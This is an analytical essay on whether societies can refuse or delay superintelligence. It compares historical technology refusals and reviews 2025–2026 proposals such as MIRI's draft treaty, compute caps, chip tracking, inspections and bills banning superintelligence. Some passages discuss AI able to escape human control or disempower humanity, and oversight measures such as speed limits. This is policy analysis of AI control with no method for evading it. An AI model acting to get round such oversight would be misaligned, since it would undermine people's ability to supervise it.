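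That calculation includes people who don't exist yet. Bostrom recognised that speed matters much more to someone who cares only about people alive now. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than roughly 7.5 percentage points to save more of today's people than would die because of it. Cutting the risk from 10 to 5 per cent would not be enough, though it easily would be on Bostrom's billion-year calculation. It would also be enough for people alive now if superintelligence could prevent only a third of deaths, since the threshold would then be 2.5 points.

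Bostrom's argument supports delaying superintelligence, but not giving it up. He wants people to settle the galaxies eventually, so if that requires superintelligence, never building it would forfeit nearly everything he values. A society that has enough could reasonably reply that it has no duty to fill the universe with people. That reply would be harder to justify to its members with incurable diseases, who don't have enough. Amish patients go to outside hospitals for treatments that their communities could never have developed, but if every country gave up superintelligence, patients would have nowhere to go for any cures that only superintelligence could find.

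## What past refusals of technology achieved

The Amish refuse technologies only for themselves, but Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted everyone to refuse. In a 2000 essay for Wired, he singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited harm. He thought defensive shields would either come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. He therefore proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" as well as the technologies themselves.

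Joy was encouraged that the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. By his account, it did so because such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research would have helped its enemies build them. He admitted that verification would be harder in his three fields because companies were developing them commercially, and inspectors have more trouble when forbidden work resembles permitted work. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published the following month, called his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic.

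Joy's evidence came almost entirely from weapons. Two later projects searched for refusals more widely.

### Two ways of picking cases

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has described his list of technological restraint as about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more study. He includes almost any promising technology that people delayed, abandoned or never built, whatever their reasons. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his summary of the project on Verfassungsblog, gives varied examples. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Maas scores each case subjectively for how strong the restraint was and how well it transfers to artificial general intelligence.

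AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers only cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would have harmed other people. The flying shuttle doesn't qualify, since nobody was tempted by it. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then answer the same set of questions about each promising one. They have published three full studies, and the group's running list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, roughly estimates the value of what people gave up in each.

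The largest example is geoengineering, which here means spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A taboo kept scientists to one or two papers a year on the subject until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke it in 2006. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Two teams had tried to run outdoor experiments since 2010, but opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups stopped both. Governments won't deploy an untested technology, and one argument against testing this one is that it hasn't been shown to be safe. The restraint isn't complete. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes a start-up,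 Make Sunsets, that began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022, though in amounts far too small to affect the climate.

For nuclear power, the list puts the loss in countries that restrict it at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Italy banned it outright. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety rules in the United States made plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity cut the cost by a steady fraction. After that, builders had fewer plants to learn from, so limits on using the technology also slowed its development.

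In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, and estimates that not running them lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. These figures are very rough, since its written summary gives only "many thousands of lives". Ethics boards have good reason to refuse such trials, because they get the blame if a volunteer dies but not if thousands of people die waiting for a vaccine.

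These totals overstate the temptation. A large country that paid for geoengineering would gain a net benefit of roughly $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the benefit to the world. Pfizer would have earned little extra by selling the same vaccine two months sooner. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. They are good evidence that social norms can outweigh a large benefit shared among many people, but much weaker evidence that norms can outweigh a benefit that one company or government could keep.

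### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's abandonment of guns, the best-known refusal of a technology in history, mostly didn't happen. Portuguese traders brought muskets to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and, according to Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT), the local lord bought two and had a swordsmith copy them. Guns were important in the civil wars that brought the Tokugawa shoguns to power in 1603. In his 1979 book Giving Up the Gun, Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, claimed that the Japanese then returned to the sword and lived almost without guns for more than two hundred years. Kevin Kelly counted Japan's return to the sword among his few exceptions to the rule that societies keep what works, and Maas lists it as a 250-year ban.

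Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* why Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up guns. Villagers owned guns throughout the period and used them against the boar and deer that ate their crops. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. A decree of 1588 ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, but officials were mainly interested in who could carry swords. The historian David Howell, as summarised on the wiki Samurai Archives, dates the first limits on peasants' guns to 1657.

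People largely gave up shooting one another. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other, and even rebels used their guns only for signalling. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and Enomoto mentions a man who lost his because the village thought him selfish. The shoguns also restricted gunmaking, and Japanese smiths kept to matchlocks while European armies moved on to flintlocks and then percussion caps. Even so, the lord of Sendai secretly built up an arsenal, according to MLIT.

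This arrangement lasted about two centuries, until the country faced disorder at home and American warships offshore. It was possible because one government had won the wars and no foreign power was putting pressure on it. Peace made guns less useful, so this case offers little evidence about whether a society can give up a weapon it needs.

### Genes and embryos

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses might escape. They had no legal power, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier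 experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years, as the fears came to look exaggerated. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

The pause lasted seven months. Nobody at Asilomar was trying to give up genetic engineering, and the pause succeeded as a delay partly because few laboratories could do the work and all of them expected to resume it.

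Societies have come closer to truly giving up human cloning. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, dozens of countries banned the use of cloning to produce a baby. Chinese researchers reported cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical obstacles have shrunk, but nobody has presented credible evidence of a cloned child. Few people want one, because a clone brings its parents no particular advantage and infertile couples have other treatments.

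Editing the genes of embryos, which changes what the child will pass on to descendants, was a harder test of refusal. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until it was safe and had broad public support. Less than three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China then made the practice a specific criminal offence.

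He Jiankui had little to gain besides fame, and doctors already had safer ways to stop an HIV-positive father from infecting his children. The norm against editing embryos still failed to stop him, because one small team could do the work in private. But the norm recovered, as other scientists condemned him almost unanimously and clinics did not rush to follow. A prohibition on embryo editing can survive a breach like this because three children born from edited embryos don't endanger anyone else.

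### Bombs and germs

Most countries that considered nuclear weapons never built them. States have undertaken or considered about 31 to 38 programmes, according to Verfassungsblog. Ten states, including South Africa, have built their own bomb, so between 68 and 74 per cent of the programmes did not produce one. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now.

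Countries gave up their nuclear weapons programmes for different reasons. Sweden ended its research around 1968, when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after years of argument about cost and whether a bomb would make the country safer. The United States pressed South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s to give up their programmes, and both relied on American protection. Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to let each other inspect their nuclear plants. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart around 1990, as the Cold War ended and white rule neared its end. Bombing and United Nations inspectors ended Iraq's programme, so it doesn't belong with these cases.

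The attempt to rid the world of nuclear bombs failed almost at once. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946, an international agency would have controlled the dangerous parts of nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were running, and the Soviet Union refused. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), one group of researchers concludes from this that an AI plan that locks in one country's lead won't look fair to its rivals. Joy, following the historian Richard Rhodes, thought Stalin would almost certainly have rejected any version of the plan.

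President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, although trials in the Pacific had suggested that germ weapons could work over large areas. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975, had no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its own weapons programme, much of it behind a civilian front called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Soviet officials apparently assumed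 that the Americans were cheating too.

Joy's "shining example" supports only half of his case. The United States gave up biological weapons for good and doesn't seem to have suffered for it. But neither its example nor the Biological Weapons Convention stopped the Soviet Union, which hid a very large programme for well over a decade. The United States could withstand being deceived because it also had a nuclear deterrent.

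### A refusal made in advance

All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might barely respond to it, and few natural predators could digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making such an organism, warned in the journal Science against creating one. Some of them say in Think Global Health that making one could be feasible within 10 to 30 years.

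The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports a belief that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that a UNESCO ethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have ruled out paying for such work. It also reports that in February 2026 the World Health Organization supported continued work on useful mirror molecules but firmly opposed work on anything that replicates. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, to prepare for later regulation of the key technologies.

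It is too early to call this a success, since nobody has yet been able to gain by breaking the ban. The research it permits may also undermine it. A United Nations advisory board, quoted in BBC Science Focus, found in March 2026 that laboratories had already made mirror enzymes able to copy mirror genetic material, and that further progress could let more people try to make a whole mirror organism. Still, scientists stopped while there was no industry to resist them, which Joy had urged and which almost never happens.

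### The failures Mechanize cites

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think these successes concern the wrong technologies. Countries can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job. They argue that the real test is a technology with unique capabilities, and they predict that prevention fails when such a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They give nuclear weapons and three other examples.

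Catholic monarchs in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored printers but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs out. Samuel Slater memorized the workings of a cotton mill, left England in 1789, and was soon building one in Rhode Island. Parliament repealed the ban in 1843. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which gave officials a way to read encrypted calls. Encryption software spread over the internet anyway. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years. That is about right for the chip, which was announced in 1993, but the government didn't substantially loosen its export rules until 2000.

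These governments used the technologies themselves and tried to control what other people did with them, which is different from refusing them. Catholic kings had books printed, British mills ran on the machines Britain wouldn't export, and American officials encrypted their own messages. These cases are good evidence that designs leak, which matters for any ban that depends on export controls, but they don't show what happens when the leading powers all want to go without a technology.

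Printing is also an awkward case for Mechanize. Muslims in the Ottoman Empire had no officially approved press for books in Turkish until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the sultans ever banned printing or there was simply little demand. Either way, a large and powerful state went without a technology that was transforming its neighbours.

### Does a decisive advantage always win?

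The entries below are rough judgements, made as far as possible from what people could have known at the time.

| Case | Immediate advantage | Substitutes | Capable actors | Visibility of a breach | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns as weapons, Tokugawa Japan | Small in peacetime | Swords, bows | The shogun and over 200 lords | High for use, low for storage | About 200 years |
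| Recombinant DNA | Large for science, slow for business | Few | Dozens of laboratories | Low until publication | 7 months, as planned |
| Human cloning | Very small | Fertility treatment | Dozens of laboratories | Low until someone announces it | Since 1997 |
| Embryo editing | Small | Embryo screening | Hundreds of laboratories | Low until someone announces it | Under 3 years before the first breach |
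| Nuclear weapons | Overwhelming, after years of work | A nuclear-armed ally | A few dozen states | Fairly high, and very high for a test | Decades in most states; nine have the bomb |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Dozens of states | Very low | Since 1969 in the US; never in the USSR |
| Mirror life | None yet | Mirror molecules made chemically | None yet | Low | Since 2024 |
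| Printing licences | Large | Scribes, a poor one | Any sizeable town | High for books, low for presses | Varied; evasion was constant |
| British machinery exports | Large | Hand labour, a poor one | Several countries | Low | Leaked from the start; repealed 1843 |
| Encryption controls | Large | Weak encryption, a poor one | Anyone with a computer | Very low | Under 10 years |

The table contains no case in which every capable actor gave up a technology that offered a quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantage. This is evidence for the decisive-advantage hypothesis. Most of the long-lasting refusals were of technologies that offered little at the time, and where the advantage was large, somebody went ahead.

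But in the clearest failures, those to control printing, machinery and encryption, many people could also copy the technology, and the authorities had trouble detecting it. It's therefore unclear from these cases whether control failed because the rewards were large or because cheating was easy.

Comparing nuclear and germ weapons separates these explanations better. Nuclear weapons offered a far greater advantage. But few states could build them, the plants were hard to hide, and most programmes ended. Germ weapons offered a nuclear-armed superpower very little, but it could make them in secret, and the Soviet Union did so on an enormous scale despite promising not to. If advantage were all that mattered, states should have been readier to give up germ weapons than nuclear ones.

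Mechanize could reply that an ally's nuclear protection is a substitute for a bomb. This explains South Korea and Taiwan well, but not Britain and France, which had American protection and built bombs anyway, or South Africa, which had no such ally and dismantled its bombs. The advantage of a weapon also depends on who else has one. Argentina wanted a bomb much less once it could see that Brazil wasn't building one.

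The record also contains very few real tests. If serious attempts to refuse a decisive technology succeeded one time in three, the chance of three failures in a row would still be (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. The table contains only one serious attempt at a worldwide refusal of such a technology, the Baruch Plan. The record is therefore compatible with Mechanize's claim that prevention "will fail", and also with the much weaker claim that it usually fails.

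### Forgotten refusals and false ones

People underestimate how common restraint is because historians pay more attention to the weapons that countries built than to those that stayed on paper. Verfassungsblog cites physicist Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States also considered and abandoned radiological "death dust" and cruise missiles with nuclear ramjets. Maas adds that hindsight makes such decisions look easy, because people assume that a technology nobody built could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

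Even technologies used for a long time can be forgotten, and ideas that never get past a committee leave far less evidence behind. *Technically Lost*, an essay on Maas's blog, mentions that printers in the medieval Middle East used cast-tin blocks from the ninth century to the fourteenth, and that scholars only recently rediscovered this industry.

The opposite mistake is to count a technology as refused when it was just a bad idea. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and French hovertrains had to compete with ordinary fast trains that could use existing stations. Maas says electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because drivers thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the limited batteries of the time seem at least as good an explanation. His list also includes the Japanese gun ban that historians say never happened.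 He acknowledges that the list is preliminary, but a quarter or a half of it could disappear on closer study.

Neither project can show how often restraint works, because each was a search for examples of restraint. Suppose 100 of Maas's 160 cases hold up. People would then have resisted half of the comparable temptations if they had faced 200, but only 1 per cent if they had faced 10,000, and nobody knows the total. The lists are more useful for showing which conditions make refusal easier.

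### Where AI falls

Maas doubts that AI meets those conditions. When a single country or company held back, it was often because the technology needed long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, because one institution controlled the work, or because the public disliked the technology. He judged in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker for AI, and that AI lacked many of the features that had helped countries agree on weapons bans. He still thinks restraint is worth preparing as a backup.

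AI looks more like printing than cloning in offering an immediate advantage, since each improved model makes money. Superintelligence could differ from earlier models. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a machine that kills everyone. If governments came to believe that, they would no longer see an advantage in building one, but many currently expect to gain.

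Existing AI is a reasonable substitute for some of what people hope to get from superintelligence. The same supplement proposes that people keep today's chatbots and that medical AI continue under supervision. But a better chatbot would not protect a government that fears a rival's superintelligence, and no ally can yet offer the kind of protection that America offered its allies with nuclear weapons.

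Of the factors compared here, the number of capable actors is the most favourable to restricting AI, because only a few companies can train the most capable models. But this advantage is shrinking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so a training run that uses $1 billion worth of computing today would need about $17,000 worth, even if chips got no cheaper. A ban that still allowed research into more efficient training would at first have to control only a few actors, as with nuclear weapons, but eventually a great many, as with encryption.

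Large data centres are hard to hide, but AI Impacts points out that one training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. This is Joy's problem of telling forbidden work from permitted work. Detection would become harder once a dangerous model existed, because copies could run on much smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, concludes that it would be far easier never to train such a model than to contain it.

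A refusal to build superintelligence would also have to hold far better than most of the refusals in the table. Nuclear non-proliferation counts as a success even though nine states have nuclear weapons, and the norm against editing embryos survived He Jiankui's violation of it, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be a catastrophe for everyone. If ten actors could each build one, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, the chance that none had built one after 20 years would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With two such actors, it would be about 67 per cent.

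## The attempts since 2025 to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence for people to sign. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted before there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

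The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denies that this conditional prohibition is a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He thinks it only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might kill everyone. But nobody yet knows how to meet that requirement, so for now it would have the same effect as a ban. The statement leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree and how much public support counts as strong.

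Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the prince and the AI pioneer, but the signers' political range was more unusual. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and several evangelical leaders also signed. A signer writing for the British defence think tank RUSI counts more than 800 prominent signers. One count of all signatures was 71,390, and the Future of Life Institute also lists 134,015. The signatures are evidence of broad support but not of scientific consensus, since researchers who disagreed could simply not sign.

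Two longer documents explain how a prohibition would work. Aguirre, who runs the Institute, had published his plan, *Keep the Future Human*, seven months earlier. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be lethal, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

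### Defining what is banned

A law against superintelligence needs a definition that a court can apply. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of a proposal in the US Congress, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

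A system that matches people across many tasks is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model the day the two politicians announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as AGI. The ban's literal wording might cover a product already on sale. In a post on X, Senator Bernie Sanders described a narrower target, a mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control.

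ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group drafted for the British Parliament, defines superintelligence as any AI that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. An AI that posed no such threat could still be legal, however well it performed on tests.

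Nobody can reliably check whether a system fits these definitions until it exists, and by then it may be too late. ControlAI's draft law would therefore forbid steps that lead towards superintelligence. Developers could go to prison for deliberately improving an AI's ability to do any of four things without real human direction: attack computer systems, manipulate people into serious harm, acquire money, or develop dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Automating AI research would also be a crime. Good intentions would not be a defence, and the law would bind the British government too. It would reach well beyond superintelligence. For example, a security firm might be prosecuted for training an AI to break into its clients' networks to find the holes before criminals do.

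MIRI's researchers define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their proposed treaty would presume that any developer who exceeded its limits without permission was building superintelligence, so inspectors would never have to prove it.

### Finding the chips

Most of those limits apply to computing power, because it is much harder to copy or hide than software. Each training run consists of an enormous number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and frontier runs need thousands of specialised chips. Under MIRI's draft, any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them if necessary. Owners could keep their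 chips and use them remotely.

The treaty would track each new chip from factory to data centre. This would be relatively easy because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI processors need. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. MIRI's researchers suggest copying that arrangement.

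Chips already sold are harder to track. Governments would have to check sales records, electricity use and satellite images, interview technicians and reward informants. MIRI's researchers reject voluntary declarations because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

### Capping training and operation

The two plans set very different limits.

| | Aguirre | MIRI's draft |
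|---|---|---|
| Training that developers must report | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²² FLOP, with prior approval |
| Training that nobody may do | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | Counts towards the total | No more than 10²³ FLOP |
| Speed of operation | No more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No fixed figure, but inspectors may set limits |
| Research into better algorithms | Mostly allowed | Mostly forbidden for general-purpose AI |

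The training cap Aguirre proposed in March 2025 was higher than anything developers had used by then. He wants the cap to block superintelligence, and would manage AGI mainly through regulation and strict liability. The cap also counts the computation used for any other model that supplied training data, so a developer couldn't evade it by having a huge model teach a small one. He would also limit an AI's speed to roughly the output of 100,000 H100 chips, to stop it from thinking too fast for people to supervise.

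MIRI's cap is a thousand times lower, and by mid-2025 developers had exceeded it with 50 to 100 models. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. The researchers want to stop before AI can do AI research by itself, and they leave a wide margin because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. Inspectors could approve exceptions above the cap for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

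A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half their theoretical top speed in low-precision arithmetic would reach Aguirre's training cap in 117 days and MIRI's in less than three hours. An operator could therefore break MIRI's proposed treaty between inspections, so occasional inspections would not be enough to enforce it.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

A cap on computation limits what a model can do only while training methods stay the same. At the threefold yearly fall in computation that MIRI's researchers cite, a capability that takes C operations today will take, after n years,

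C / 3ⁿ

After three years, training a model of a given capability would take 1/27 of the compute it takes today. A developer who used the full 10²⁴ FLOP allowed by a cap would then get a model as capable as one that needs 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To hold capability steady, the authorities would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. After 4.2 years they would have to lower it to 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week, and inspectors wouldn't be monitoring a cluster that small.

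Aguirre cites a slower rate of 2.5 times a year for image recognition, which cuts the computation needed to about 1/16 after three years. He admits that a cap won't be useful for very long if frontier AI improves that fast, and he would let an international agency lower it as needed. But progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about 1.8 years of progress at the threefold rate. Another such discovery could suddenly make a carefully adjusted cap far too high.

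MIRI's plan aims to stop this progress. Governments would ban research into making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, into better AI chips, and into training spread over many small sites. The ban would cover teaching, funding and publishing such work. Research on AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. If the ban slowed the yearly gain from threefold to 20 per cent, the same 27-fold loosening would take 18 years instead of three.

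Such a ban would restrict speech as well as work. The precedent is a 1946 US law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. A 1979 case might have settled the question, but the government dropped it. The government had been trying to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb.

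### Verification

Aguirre would build much of the inspection into the chips. Phones already contain hardware that blocks unapproved software and lets owners lock a stolen device remotely. AI chips could likewise connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. A regulator could also check where a chip is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if a chip answers a signed message within two thousandths of a second, it must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

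He thinks current chips have the hardware for a first version of this, but MIRI's researchers expect those chips to have flaws that a determined government could exploit. They think secure chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they want American and Chinese inspectors on site. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. The inspectors could also have operators connect chips with slow cables, which are good enough for running a finished model but not for training a large one.

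Two parts of this plan look weak. One is the procedure for inspecting a suspected secret site, which would need the agreement of every member of the treaty's Executive Council. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the other side would still have its spies and informants, but suspicion is less useful than an inspection.

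The other is that the plan concentrates on training and mostly leaves people free to run existing models. MIRI's researchers justified this in 2025 by arguing that existing AI couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, authorities would also have to police what models were doing, which is much harder. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, so restricting training may no longer be enough.

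### Enforcement

ControlAI's draft would allow life sentences for individuals. Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would order the forbidden models destroyed. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

Countries are harder to punish. MIRI's draft starts with trade sanctions and visa bans, but as a last resort would permit members to sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Members could do this even to a country that had never signed, and the other members would agree not to treat it as aggression. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The others could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

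The researchers include these provisions openly as a deterrent. They point out that the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 without any such treaty. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat would be much less believable against the United States or China, so the treaty would depend on both of these main parties still wanting it.

### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

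No government had adopted a plan like these by December 2026. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in September. He argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that built it, rather than be a weapon that a country could wield. He wants Britain to pursue an international ban as well as its own. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government wouldn't support the proposed ban but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

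Senator Bernie Sanders' office announced the American proposal on 3 September in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The proposal would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules. The government would also have to seek agreements with other countries. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. Earlier in the year, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new data centres. His office's announcement of that bill, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and cites similarly conditional remarks by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

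The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have only talked. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, according to a column by Catherine Thorbecke, but he gave no details. China said both countries should keep AI under human control. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It contains more specific promises, including shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

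Anthropic's decision to delay its next big training run by at least six weeks has had a more direct but small effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about a seventeenth of six weeks, which is plausible when one company delays only its largest run and its rivals continue.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it would do |
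|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Petition | Refuse until two conditions hold |
| MIRI's treaty | Researchers' draft | Refuse until the danger has passed, perhaps for decades |
| Sobel's bill | Before Parliament, without government support | Refuse |
| Sanders and Casar's proposal | Not law | Refuse superintelligence, delay other advanced AI |
| Data-centre moratorium | Not law | Delay |
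| Trump–Xi talks | Statements by each side, no published limits | Regulate at most |
| Paris Call | Voluntary declaration | Regulate |
| Anthropic's postponement | One company's decision | Delay |

Governments can act quickly when they want to. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable models, which forced the company to switch them off for everyone. The models were back by July. The episode shows that the US government can already stop an American company from offering a model, but not that it wants to stop anyone from training one.

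### What the public wants

Supporters of a ban often claim public support. The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans with its statement. Hardin reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported continuing unregulated development.

The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed this up as 95 per cent of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't support that, because his 95 per cent is everyone who didn't endorse unregulated development, including people with no opinion and people who would be happy with a few safety rules. The 64 per cent figure is much better evidence, but it is for a conditional ban like the one in the statement, and some of those people would presumably oppose the permanent ban that Sanders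 wants.

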